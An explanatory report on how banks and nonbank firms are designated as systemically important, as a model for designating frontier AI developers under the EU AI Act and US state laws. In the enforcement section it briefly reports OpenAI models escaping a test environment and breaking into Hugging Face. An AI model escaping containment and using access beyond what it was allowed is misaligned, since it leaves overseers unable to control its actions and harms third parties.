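# Designating systemically important financial institutions as a model for designating frontier AI developers

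## How are systemically important banks identified, and what must they do?

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators began to name individual banks and other financial firms whose failure could damage the whole financial system, and to put extra requirements on them. Some writers on AI policy want governments to do something similar with frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most existing AI rules instead apply once a model or company passes a threshold, often one of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Designation is an official act or finding that places a named firm under extra requirements. Whether it would suit AI developers depends on how it works in finance, where regulators have developed it furthest for banks.

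### Why a bank's failure harms others

In finance, systemic risk is the risk that trouble at one firm or in one market spreads and impairs the whole financial system. The EU's AI Act uses the same phrase for dangers from the most capable general-purpose AI models. Banks owe each other money, so when one cannot pay, its lenders take losses and may fail to pay their own lenders. Customers who relied on the failed bank to make payments or hold their securities have to go elsewhere, and if the bank had a large share of that business, its rivals may be unable to take it on quickly. A big failure also makes depositors and investors doubt banks that had no dealings with the failed one.

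The bank's owners bear little of this damage. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*, chapter SCO40 of the international rulebook for bank supervisors, starts from the premise that a bank maximising its own returns can rationally take more risk than is good for the system, because it does not count other people's losses.

Expected rescues make matters worse. A government would often rather bail out a very large bank than let it collapse, which is why such banks are called "too big to fail". Lenders who expect a bailout have less reason to charge for risk or monitor the bank, so it can borrow more cheaply than a smaller rival that is just as risky. Shareholders keep the gain if a gamble pays off, but taxpayers share the loss if it goes badly wrong. Economists call this moral hazard, and the Basel Committee points out that it makes distress more likely.

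The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that the G20 set up, publishes the list of global systemically important banks (G-SIBs) every November. It named the first group in November 2011, as part of a package of measures on systemically important financial institutions (SIFIs), the wider class of firms whose distress could threaten the financial system. The Basel Committee, made up of bank supervisors from many countries, wrote the scoring method and recommends which banks to list. The FSB and national authorities then make the final decisions. Only the national authorities can compel a bank to act. The Basel Committee (2026) describes its decisions as having "no legal force" and relies on its members to carry them out. In the United States, a separate council of regulators, the Financial Stability Oversight Council, can designate financial firms other than banks.

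### How the score works

The score estimates how much damage a bank's failure would do, regardless of how likely that failure is. A badly run bank and a well-run bank with identical balance sheets get identical scores. The Basel Committee intended this, and compares the score to the loss a lender suffers when a borrower defaults rather than to the probability of default.

Each year supervisors collect data from a sample of banks that represents the world's banking sector. The sample consists of the 75 largest banks by total exposures, any others that were G-SIBs the year before, and banks that national supervisors add on their own judgement. Each bank's score is based on thirteen indicators in five categories, and each category counts for 20 percent.

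| Category | Indicators, with weight in the total score | Why it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size | Total exposures (20%) | Other banks cannot quickly replace a large bank's activities |
| Interconnectedness | Assets held against other financial firms (6.67%), liabilities to them (6.67%), securities outstanding (6.67%) | Losses travel along contracts between firms |
| Substitutability | Assets held in custody for clients (6.67%), payments (6.67%), underwriting of debt and shares (3.33%), trading volume (3.33%) | Clients and markets lose a service that few others provide |
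| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives (6.67%), assets that are hard to value from market prices (6.67%), securities held for trading or available for sale (6.67%) | A complicated bank takes longer and costs more to wind down |
| Cross-border activity | Claims on other countries (10%), liabilities to them (10%) | Several countries must coordinate the clean-up |

For each indicator, the calculation divides the bank's amount by the total for the whole sample and multiplies by 10,000:

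indicator score = 10,000 × (bank's amount ÷ sample total)

At the end of 2024, for instance, the banks in the sample had total exposures of about €112.3 trillion, according to the Basel Committee's page of data and thresholds, *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*. A bank with €3.37 trillion of exposures therefore had 3 percent of the total, or 300 points for size. Each category score is the average of its indicator scores, except that in the substitutability category, underwriting and trading volume each count half as much as either of the other two indicators. The overall score is the simple average of the five category scores, rounded to the nearest whole point.

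Substitutability is the one exception. In 2013 the Committee found that this category was raising the scores of banks that dominate payments, underwriting and custody more than it had intended, so it capped the category at 500 points. Substitutability can therefore add at most 100 points to a bank's overall score.

A bank that scores 130 or more is a G-SIB. Scores from 130 up are grouped into buckets 100 points wide, each with a capital surcharge. Capital here means funding from shareholders, which can absorb losses without the bank defaulting. The surcharge is a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans and investments count for more.

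Suppose a bank has 3 percent of the sample's total in size, 2.5 percent in interconnectedness, 4 percent in substitutability, 3.5 percent in complexity and 3 percent in cross-border activity. Its category scores are 300, 250, 400, 350 and 300. They average 320, which puts the bank in bucket 2 with a surcharge of 1.5 percent. If its derivatives business grows until its complexity share reaches 4.2 percent, its complexity score rises to 420 and its overall score to 334. The bank is then in bucket 3, where the surcharge is 2 percent. If it has $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, the extra half a percentage point means $5 billion more capital.

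The surcharge changes in steps rather than with each point of the score. An increase from 320 to 329 would have added nothing to the bank's surcharge, but reaching 330 adds the full $5 billion.

The scores are also relative. According to the Basel Committee's figures, the sample's total exposures grew by 69 percent between the end of 2013 and the end of 2024. A bank that grew at that pace kept the same size score, although far more money would be at stake if it failed. The Committee fixed the cut-off and the bucket boundaries at the end of 2012 and has not moved them, so the method identifies banks that are large compared with other banks but would not detect that the whole sector had become more dangerous. Because the scores are based on shares of a total, any bank that shrinks also raises the scores of all the others.

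Supervisors can override the scores by adding a bank that scores below 130 or moving a bank to a different bucket. SCO40 reserves this for exceptional cases and requires documented, verifiable evidence about the effects of the bank's failure. Supervisors may not argue that the bank is safe or that its home country has good procedures for winding banks down. A home supervisor needs a stronger case to lower its own bank's requirement than to raise it, while a foreign supervisor needs a stronger case to raise the requirement than to lower it. This makes it harder for supervisors to favor their own country's banks or burden foreign competitors, though the Basel Committee explains the asymmetry only by saying that its standards are minimums.

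### The 2026 list

The FSB published its latest list on 25 November 2026. It has the same 29 banks as the year before, and only two changed buckets. Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China's Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026) reported that BNP Paribas moved up from bucket 2 to 3 and Japan's MUFG moved down from 2 to 1. Changes in the complexity category contributed most to the movement in scores.

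| Bucket | Score | Surcharge | Banks on the 2026 list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | None |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | JPMorgan Chase |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC, Industrial and Commercial Bank of China |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | Agricultural Bank of China, Bank of China, Barclays, China Construction Bank, Crédit Agricole, Goldman Sachs, UBS |
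| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | 16 banks, among them Deutsche Bank, Mizuho and MUFG |

The Committee deliberately leaves the top bucket empty to discourage the largest bank from growing further, since moving up would mean a much higher capital requirement. If a bank ever reached the top bucket, the Committee would add another above it.

The process is slow. The 2026 list uses data from the end of 2025 (March 2026 for Japanese banks), but BNP Paribas does not have to meet its higher surcharge until 1 January 2028, two years after the date of its data. Reductions take effect immediately unless the national authority chooses to delay them.

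MUFG's surcharge may not fall. The international list sets a minimum, and national law determines what a bank must hold. Japan also designates banks that matter to its domestic system, and a bank on both lists must meet the higher of the two surcharges. MUFG's domestic rate is 1.5 percent, so its actual surcharge will stay the same unless Japan's Financial Services Agency changes that rate, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 explained in *三菱UFJ、G-SIBの区分が2から1に下がる FSBが2026年のリストを公表* (2026).

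### What else a designated bank must do

The surcharge makes failure less likely. The other requirements mostly aim to limit the damage if a bank fails anyway, and they apply to every bank on the list, whatever its bucket, according to the FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025).

One requirement is total loss-absorbing capacity, or TLAC. A G-SIB must fund part of its business with capital and with long-term debt that the authorities can write off or turn into shares if the bank fails. The holders of that debt then pay to rebuild the bank, as taxpayers did in 2008. Regulators phased the standard in from January 2019, and since 2022 the minimum has been 18 percent of risk-weighted assets. In principle, TLAC also reduces moral hazard before any failure, because investors who know they will bear the loss have a reason to charge for risk.

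Every G-SIB also needs a resolution plan, or "living will", that describes how the authorities could wind down or restructure the whole group without stopping the services that others depend on. Supervisors from the main countries where the bank operates meet in a crisis management group and regularly assess whether the plan would work. The rest of the package is closer supervision of the bank's risk controls, its governance, and its ability to add up its exposures across the group quickly and accurately. This ability matters because a bank is hard to rescue or close if it cannot tell how much a failing counterparty owes it.

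So a bank that goes from 129 points to 130 faces a much bigger change than the first surcharge of 1 percent, because the whole regime begins to apply at 130. Above that line, moving between buckets changes a bank's capital requirement by half a percentage point or one percentage point.

### Shrinking for the year-end

Most of the indicators are measured only on the last day of the financial year. Because capital requirements rise in steps between buckets, a bank just above a threshold can lower its requirement by briefly reducing its indicators at year-end. The invented bank at 334 points would drop back to 329 if it cut its complexity indicators by roughly 6 percent on 31 December. It could rebuild the positions in January and would need $5 billion less capital.

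A 2019 European Central Bank working paper by Markus Behn and colleagues found that systemically important banks lowered their capital requirements by cutting back a range of activities at year-end. The cuts were larger at banks that had more to gain from a lower systemic-importance score, and at banks whose balance sheets were easier to adjust. According to FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank 'window dressing'*, the Committee's researchers attributed around half of the year-end contractions they observed to window-dressing, and the Committee singled out derivatives as the area where banks made sizeable adjustments.

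The Basel Committee's March 2024 consultation, *Global systemically important banks*, called the practice "unacceptable". It leaves a few banks holding too little capital, and it can also disrupt markets. When large banks all pull back from a market in the same week, that market may not function properly. Because scores are relative, the practice also gives banks that avoid it higher scores than they should have.

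To remedy this, the Committee proposed replacing year-end values with averages over the year. It considered averaging quarter-end, month-end or daily figures, and saw benefits in using daily figures, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Basel Committee consultative document G-SIBs revised assessment framework* (2024). If a bank cut an indicator by 20 percent for the last week of December, its reported figure would fall by the full 20 percent under the year-end rule, 5 percent with quarter-end averaging, 1.7 percent with month-end averaging, and less than 0.4 percent with daily averaging. A bank could still get the full 20 percent reduction under quarter-end or month-end averaging by repeating the cut at every reporting date, but under daily averaging it would have to keep the indicator down all year.

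Three industry associations, GFMA, IIF and ISDA, objected that the proposal did not rest on "robust evidence" of window-dressing. They are partly right. Activity can fall in late December for other reasons, such as clients closing their books, and the Committee's own estimate leaves about half of the contraction to such causes. But the best evidence for window-dressing is that the banks with the most to gain from a lower score cut back the most. A seasonal lull in demand would not explain that pattern, and it is hard to explain in any other way.

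On 16 October 2026 the Basel Committee (2026) published its final amendments against window-dressing, two and a half years after proposing them and more than a decade after the first surcharges gave banks the incentive. It also opened a consultation on the whole method, which still leaves plenty to lobby over despite being a formula with thirteen published indicators. One issue is how to count banks' cross-border business within the European banking union, where a single supervisor oversees the largest banks. Mok (2026) reported that an existing allowance for such business halves BNP Paribas's cross-border activity in the G-SIB exercise, and the consultation could make that treatment permanent. Another issue is how many banks must publish their indicators. The current threshold is €200 billion of exposures, and according to Walker (2026), raising it to €350 billion would exempt 24 banks.

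### Lending, risk and rescues

Evidence on G-SIBs gives limited support to banks' long-standing warning that higher capital requirements would reduce credit to the economy. Giovanni Favara, Ivan Ivanov and Marcelo Rezende, writing in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2021, used confidential loan-by-loan data from US banks to compare what G-SIBs and other banks lent to the same kinds of firms as the surcharges came in. The G-SIBs cut lending, but the firms largely made up the difference by borrowing from other banks, and their total borrowing and investment did not noticeably suffer. Markus Behn and Alexander Schramm studied large international loans that several banks make jointly, comparing G-SIBs with other banks before and after designation. They found that G-SIBs did not reduce their overall volume of lending but shifted it towards safer borrowers.

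The two studies differ on whether designated banks lent less, possibly because they covered different kinds of loan. Neither found a credit shortage. But the American result depends on other lenders being able to step in, and it means some risk moved to banks under lighter rules.

The FSB completed an evaluation of the whole package of reforms in 2021. It found that systemically important banks were better capitalised and easier to wind down than before, and that market prices suggested investors thought a government rescue less likely. It judged the benefits to society to be well above the costs, but noted that obstacles to winding down large banks remained. However, the FSB was evaluating reforms that it had itself promoted. The effect of G-SIB status is also hard to isolate because capital rules tightened for all banks over the same years.

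A harder test came in March 2023, when depositors lost confidence in Credit Suisse, a G-SIB that met its capital requirements and had a resolution plan. The Swiss authorities could have carried out the plan, but instead they arranged a takeover by UBS over a weekend, backed by emergency central-bank loans and a state guarantee against some of the losses. Shareholders lost most of their money and holders of one class of bonds lost all of theirs, so the rescue did not simply repeat the bailouts of 2008. Still, the government did not trust the resolution plan enough to use it, and the merger left Switzerland with one global bank instead of two.

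## What happened when the United States designated firms that are not banks?

Several of the firms at the centre of the 2008 crisis were not ordinary banks. Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns were securities firms, and AIG was an insurer that had sold banks huge amounts of protection against losses on mortgage securities. None of them faced federal safety rules comparable to those for banks. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025) explains that Congress compromised in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. It let the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) designate individual firms instead of extending such rules to every insurer or securities firm above a certain size. The council designated four firms in 2013 and 2014 and none since, and all four have lost the designation.

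### A vote instead of a formula

Section 113 of the Act lets the council designate a financial company on either of two grounds. The first is that "material financial distress" at the company could threaten the financial stability of the United States. The second is that the nature, size, concentration, interconnectedness or mix of the company's activities could pose that threat, even while the company is healthy. The council based all four designations on the first ground.

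The council must weigh ten factors, plus any other "risk-related factors" it considers appropriate. The ten include how much the company has borrowed, how far it relies on short-term funding, its dealings with other large financial firms, its importance as a lender, and whether it owns assets or manages them for others. Several of these resemble the Basel Committee's indicators for banks, but they have no weights and there is no cut-off score, so two councils could apply them correctly to the same figures and reach opposite conclusions.

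The council has ten voting members: the Treasury Secretary, who chairs it, the heads of eight federal regulators, and an independent insurance expert. Designating a firm takes the votes of two-thirds of the voting members then serving, including the Secretary's, which means seven votes when every seat is filled. A firm can contest a proposed designation at a hearing before the council. If the council designates it anyway, the firm has 30 days to sue in a federal district court, which can review only whether the decision was "arbitrary and capricious". Under that test, a judge checks the council's reasoning but is not supposed to substitute a different judgement of the risk. The council must review each designation at least once a year, and removing one also takes a two-thirds vote that includes the Secretary's.

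The Federal Reserve, not the council, supervises designated firms and sets their standards for matters such as liquidity, risk management, stress tests and resolution plans.

### Four firms

| Firm | Main business | Designated | Label removed | How |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIG | Insurance | July 2013 | September 2017 | Council vote |
| GE Capital | Lending | July 2013 | June 2016 | Council vote after restructuring |
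| Prudential | Insurance | September 2013 | October 2018 | Council vote |
| MetLife | Insurance | December 2014 | March 2016 | Court ruling |

GE Capital, the finance arm of General Electric, is the best example of designation changing a firm's behaviour. It sold $272 billion of assets, cut its short-term funding by 86 percent and reorganised its corporate structure, and the council then removed its designation. It is hard to know how much of this change was due to designation, because General Electric also had commercial reasons to get out of lending and back to manufacturing.

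The council's other two votes, to release AIG and Prudential, are harder to defend. Prudential's total assets grew between its designation and its release. The council published a 66-page explanation, but the Congressional Research Service found that much of the evidence either contradicted the claim that Prudential had become less important or was heavily redacted. It also found the public case for releasing AIG hard to evaluate. Both releases came after a new administration had begun to change the council's membership.

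Steven Mnuchin, the Treasury Secretary who chaired the council for the AIG and Prudential votes, said in 2019 that designation had encouraged the companies to reduce their risks, and that it was good news that no firms were still designated. According to the Congressional Research Service, the list may also have emptied because council members doubted that designation reduced risk, or because designation had become politically untenable. It gives several reasons why designation might have become untenable. Because only four firms were designated, they could complain convincingly that the council had singled them out and left their competitors undesignated. Three of the four were insurers, so the industry could portray designation as a federal intrusion into a business that Congress had left to the states. The process was also slow and opaque.

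The Federal Reserve never finished its special standards for the insurers, which were the main protection designation was meant to provide. It struggled to adapt bank rules to insurance, and so could not show clearly what designation was supposed to achieve. The insurers were supervised and paid legal bills, but never had to meet those standards. Their history is therefore good evidence that designation is hard to sustain, but it gives almost no indication of whether stricter rules would have made them safer.

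### MetLife goes to court

MetLife was the only one of the four designated firms to sue. In *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016), Judge Rosemary Collyer of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rescinded the designation. According to the law firm Hughes Hubbard's *Risk is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2016), she found that the council had failed to follow its own guidance and to consider costs.

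The council's 2012 guidance sorted the statutory factors into six groups. Three of them (size, interconnectedness and substitutability) were for judging how much damage a firm's distress would do, and the other three (leverage, liquidity risk and existing regulation) were for judging how vulnerable the firm was to distress. With MetLife, the council assumed the distress and analysed only the consequences. The judge faulted this because an agency that changes its method has to acknowledge the change and give reasons, and the council maintained that it had changed nothing. The judge also faulted the council for assuming that MetLife's troubles would destabilise markets without estimating how large the losses would be.

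On costs, the judge relied on *Michigan v. EPA*, a 2015 decision in which the Supreme Court held that a regulator told to act where "appropriate" had to consider what its action would cost. Section 113 also uses "appropriate", in its catch-all factor. MetLife had argued that designation would cost it billions of dollars and could make it more fragile, and the council had declined to consider this.

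Jacob Lew, then Treasury Secretary, objected that the ruling imposed requirements Congress had never enacted. He had a good case on costs. The statute's catch-all covers "risk-related" factors, and the cost of complying with a rule is not obviously one of them, except to the extent that it weakens the firm. The council also had little basis for estimating that cost, since the Federal Reserve had not yet written the standards. The finding about the guidance is harder to dismiss, because the council had departed from its own published method, whatever Congress intended.

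That finding was also easy to get around, because the council could rewrite the guidance. Business groups wanted a more lasting limit, and on appeal the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber and ICI Amicus Brief* argued that the statute itself requires a firm to be vulnerable before the council can designate it. No higher court settled the matter, because the first Trump administration dropped the government's appeal in 2018. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2023), when the council revised its guidance in 2023, it maintained that the MetLife decision did not oblige it to assess either costs or the likelihood of distress. A firm that challenges a future designation could ask a court to reject that position.

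### Four versions of the guidance

The council has changed its policy on these questions with each change of party in the White House.

| Version | Activities before firms? | Costs weighed against benefits? | Likelihood of distress assessed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 | No | No | Disputed; the MetLife court held that the guidance called for it |
| 2019 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2023 | No | No | No |
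| March 2026 (proposed) | Yes | Yes | Yes, though distress need not be "reasonably likely" |

"Activities before firms" means the council first looks for risky products or practices across the whole market and asks existing regulators to deal with them. It considers designating a firm only if that fails.

A council that ignores a firm's likelihood of distress cannot tell how much designating it is worth. Suppose a firm's collapse would cost the economy $500 billion. If supervision cuts the yearly chance of collapse from 2 percent to 1 percent, it saves an average of $5 billion a year. If it cuts the chance from 0.2 percent to 0.1 percent, it saves $500 million a year, which might not cover the cost of supervision.

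Nobody can estimate such chances reliably, and a firm that looks safe may not be. AIG still had a double-A credit rating the day before the Federal Reserve agreed to rescue it in September 2008. Defenders of designation conclude that a council will act too late if it waits until a firm looks likely to fail, because new supervision takes time to work and designating a visibly weak firm could start a panic. Janet Yellen, the Treasury Secretary behind the 2023 revision, added that the steps in the 2019 guidance could take six years to complete.

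Under FSOC's current proposal, *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), the council would examine what could push a firm into distress but would not have to find that distress was reasonably likely. The proposal would otherwise make designation harder. A threat would have to be capable of causing "severe damage" to the broader economy, whereas the 2023 test was whether events could "substantially impair" the financial system's ability to support economic activity. The council would count effects on economic growth among the costs of designation. Before moving to an in-depth review, it would also identify steps that the firm or its regulators could take to remove the threat, and would generally expect them to deal with material risks within 180 days.

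The council voted unanimously on 25 March 2026 to propose these changes and took comments until 14 May. The changes do not appear to be final. According to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) of the council's July meeting, the council was still working towards a final version, and the account of its September meeting in *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) does not mention the guidance. The 2023 version remains in effect until the council adopts a replacement.

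The FSOC Improvement Act, a bill in Congress, would make part of the policy harder to reverse by requiring the council to work with a company and its main regulator to reduce the risk before designating the company. Rep. Bill Foster argues in *Rep. Foster's Bipartisan FSOC Improvement Act Passes House* (2026) that this would allow a faster response, because designation is lengthy and can delay more immediate action. The House passed the bill on 9 February 2026, and the latest step listed in LegiScan's *Bill Texts* is its referral to the Senate Banking Committee two days later. The bill will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

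Industry groups like the bill because it promises predictability. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Applauds House Passage of FSOC Improvement Act* complained of "years of regulatory whiplash" and steep requirements that distort competition between designated firms and their rivals. Public Citizen's *Comment to FSOC* (2026), a filing by advocacy groups, opposed the new guidance because it would make dangerous firms harder to designate.

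Both sides may overrate the guidance. The council had the more permissive 2023 version for over a year under the administration that wrote it, and still designated no firm. *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (CIGFO, July 2026), by the financial regulators' inspectors general, found that the council's designations committee did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter required quarterly meetings. The council explained that it had selected no company for the committee to consider. The auditors suggested amending the charter.

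### Regulating activities or regulating firms

The case for regulating activities first is partly about fairness. If a kind of lending is dangerous, a rule for everyone who does it gives no competitor an advantage and keeps business from moving to an unregulated rival. Existing regulators also know their markets better than a council of agency heads does.

But some dangers depend on how much of an activity one firm has taken on, and on what else it does. Credit protection of the kind AIG sold would have been much less threatening if fifty insurers had each sold a little of it. The council also has less power over activities than over firms. It can subject a firm to Federal Reserve supervision by its own vote, but it can only make recommendations about activities, and regulators are free to ignore them. It has formally recommended rules for an activity once, for money market funds in 2012,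 and the securities regulator then acted. According to the Congressional Research Service, regulators have adopted almost no rules of this kind since the council gave activities priority in 2019. Putting activities first has in practice meant doing little about either firms or activities, though a council could pursue both.

### Tripwires

Michael Hsu, who sat on the council as acting Comptroller of the Currency (the regulator of national banks), proposed in 2024 that the council publish metrics and thresholds for types of nonbank business such as payments and private credit. The council would assess any firm that crossed one of these "tripwires" and use its judgement to decide the outcome. If the tripwire for payment companies were $50 billion in customer balances, for example, the council would review a company that reached $51 billion but might still conclude that it was harmless.

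Hsu's idea of a tripwire has a precedent in the council's 2012 guidance. Under that guidance, the council first screened for companies that had at least $50 billion in assets and crossed one of five other thresholds, such as $20 billion of debt. It dropped this screen in 2019. Hsu's version would address the problem in the auditors' report, where no review took place because nobody had chosen a firm to review. It would also make it harder for a firm to complain that the council had singled it out. But a council that did not want to designate anyone could still review every firm and clear them all, and firms might keep their figures just below a tripwire, as banks do with their year-end scores.

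### The eight that kept the label

The council's second designation power, under Title VIII of the same Act, has a very different history. In 2012 the council designated eight financial market utilities, companies that run the systems that process payments and trades. One is CLS Bank, which settles foreign-exchange transactions. Others are clearing houses, which stand between buyer and seller to protect each if the other defaults. All eight are still designated, and the council has added no others.

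The vote required is the same, so the voting rule cannot explain the difference. The effects of designation on the company probably matter more. A utility keeps its existing regulator, whereas MetLife, which the states regulated, gained a federal supervisor accustomed to banks. The new requirements for utilities concern risk management and resemble what they already had to do. In return, utilities get access to accounts, payment services and emergency loans at the Federal Reserve. Several are also the main or only provider of their service, so they have less reason than an insurer to fear losing customers to an undesignated rival.

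The utilities' designations have also lasted partly because of the law. The Congressional Research Service notes that a utility cannot go to court if its appeal fails, and that the council has no duty to reconsider its status periodically. MetLife ended its designation through the courts, and annual reviews gave each new council a chance to release the other firms. The utilities have had neither option, so their continued designation does not by itself show that they are content with the label or that it has made them safer.

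## How do AI laws decide which models and developers to cover?

The European Union puts extra duties on AI models above a threshold of training compute, and the European Commission can add models below it. California and New York also use a compute threshold, but they put duties on the developer and reserve the heavier ones for those with large revenues.

Training compute is roughly the number of chips times the useful operations each performs per second times the length of the training run in seconds. For example, 30,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations in about 100 days. The EU's threshold is 10^25, which the same chips would reach in about ten days.

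### The EU's presumption

Article 3 of the AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products and services that depend on a model. Unlike systemic risk in finance, it need not start with a firm or market in trouble. A model can pose systemic risk while its developer is financially sound, for instance by helping users attack computer networks.

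Under the EU AI Act, a model becomes a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, as judged by benchmarks and other technical tools, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Under Article 51, any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the figure is meant to capture the most advanced models, and that the models covered may change as the technology does. The Commission can amend the figure, and must do so when technical progress makes it necessary. The official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, consolidated to 27 July 2026, still gives 10^25.

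A provider, the Act's term for a company that puts a model on the market, must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that a model will meet it. According to the Act's commentary, the notice can come before training ends because developers have to allocate computing power in advance (Hannes Snellman, *Recital 112*). Under Article 52, the provider can argue in its notification that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but the model stays covered unless the Commission accepts the argument. Hsu's tripwires for financial firms are similar, but crossing one would only start a review.

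The Commission can also designate a model, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* lists the first three as the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the quality or size of the data set, and the training compute. The rest concern the kinds of input and output a model handles, its benchmark results and its reach. Under the Annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Like the ten factors that FSOC must weigh, the criteria have no fixed weights. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it has new reasons.

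Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of the models in the category and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. It is not clear whether the Commission has published one yet.

Providers of all general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Commission uses 10^23 operations as a rough guide to which models count as general-purpose (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to test them, including with simulated attacks, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents, and to protect the models and their physical infrastructure from intruders.

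### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could withdraw or even recall a model in extreme cases. According to Cornelißen (2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*), the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public in connection with actual incidents.

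In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had got out of a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. By October, the episode had become part of the first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

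The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A developer could therefore argue that the Act doesn't cover a model still in testing, however much compute went into it. The Act's notification rule weighs against this argument, since it can apply before a model is finished. The question would matter less under a law that covered the company itself.

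### Compute and revenue in the US states

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

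Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, tell the state about critical safety incidents, and not punish employees who report serious dangers. Large developers must also publish a safety framework every year that explains how they identify and reduce major risks (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026). They must send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* exempts these summaries from public-records requests. The state Attorney General can seek civil penalties for violations.

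California's thresholds were partly the result of bargaining. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, lawmakers responded to opponents' concerns by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, excluding models below the compute threshold, and removing the Attorney General's power to adjust the definitions by regulation. A state department must recommend updates each year from 2027, but only the legislature can change the figures. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold without new legislation.

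New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, originally covered developers based on how much they had spent on compute. Amendments brought it close to California's law, with the same 10^26 and $500 million thresholds, and it applies from January 2027. Developers must publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts this deadline with California's tiered approach. The office that will oversee developers is part of the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

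The law does not cover everything done by a developer that meets the thresholds. OpenAI's revenue is far above $500 million, but Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack. This is probably because the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly, and counts losing control of a model only if someone dies or is injured.

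In November 2026 California's government published recommendations for a stronger law, including state safety standards, independent testing and a power to order emergency shutdowns. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes standards that "all AI companies must follow". If lawmakers took that literally, companies would have to meet the standards whether or not they met the thresholds.

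### What proposals would use

Earlier in the year, the Legislative Analyst's Office had reviewed a proposed California ballot measure that relied much more on company size. The measure would create a commission to regulate "frontier AI companies", defined as those that meet tests of scale and control AI systems above a capability threshold set by the commission. The text of the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* lists six indicators of scale, including a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, more than $500 million a year spent on AI research, and training compute above 10^26.

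| Law or proposal | Compute line | Company line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | 10^25, but the Commission can designate models below it | None |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | $500 million in revenue, for the heavier duties |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | $500 million in revenue |
| California ballot measure | 10^26, as one of six indicators | Valuation, capital raised, research spending, AI revenue and staff |

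The most discussed federal proposal of the autumn was a draft bill by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Politico obtained a copy in October. Under the bill, the government could block a model that threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). SB 53 uses the same thresholds in its definition of catastrophic risk. Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company had shared the text with a small number of congressional offices and that it did not include everything the company wanted (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026).

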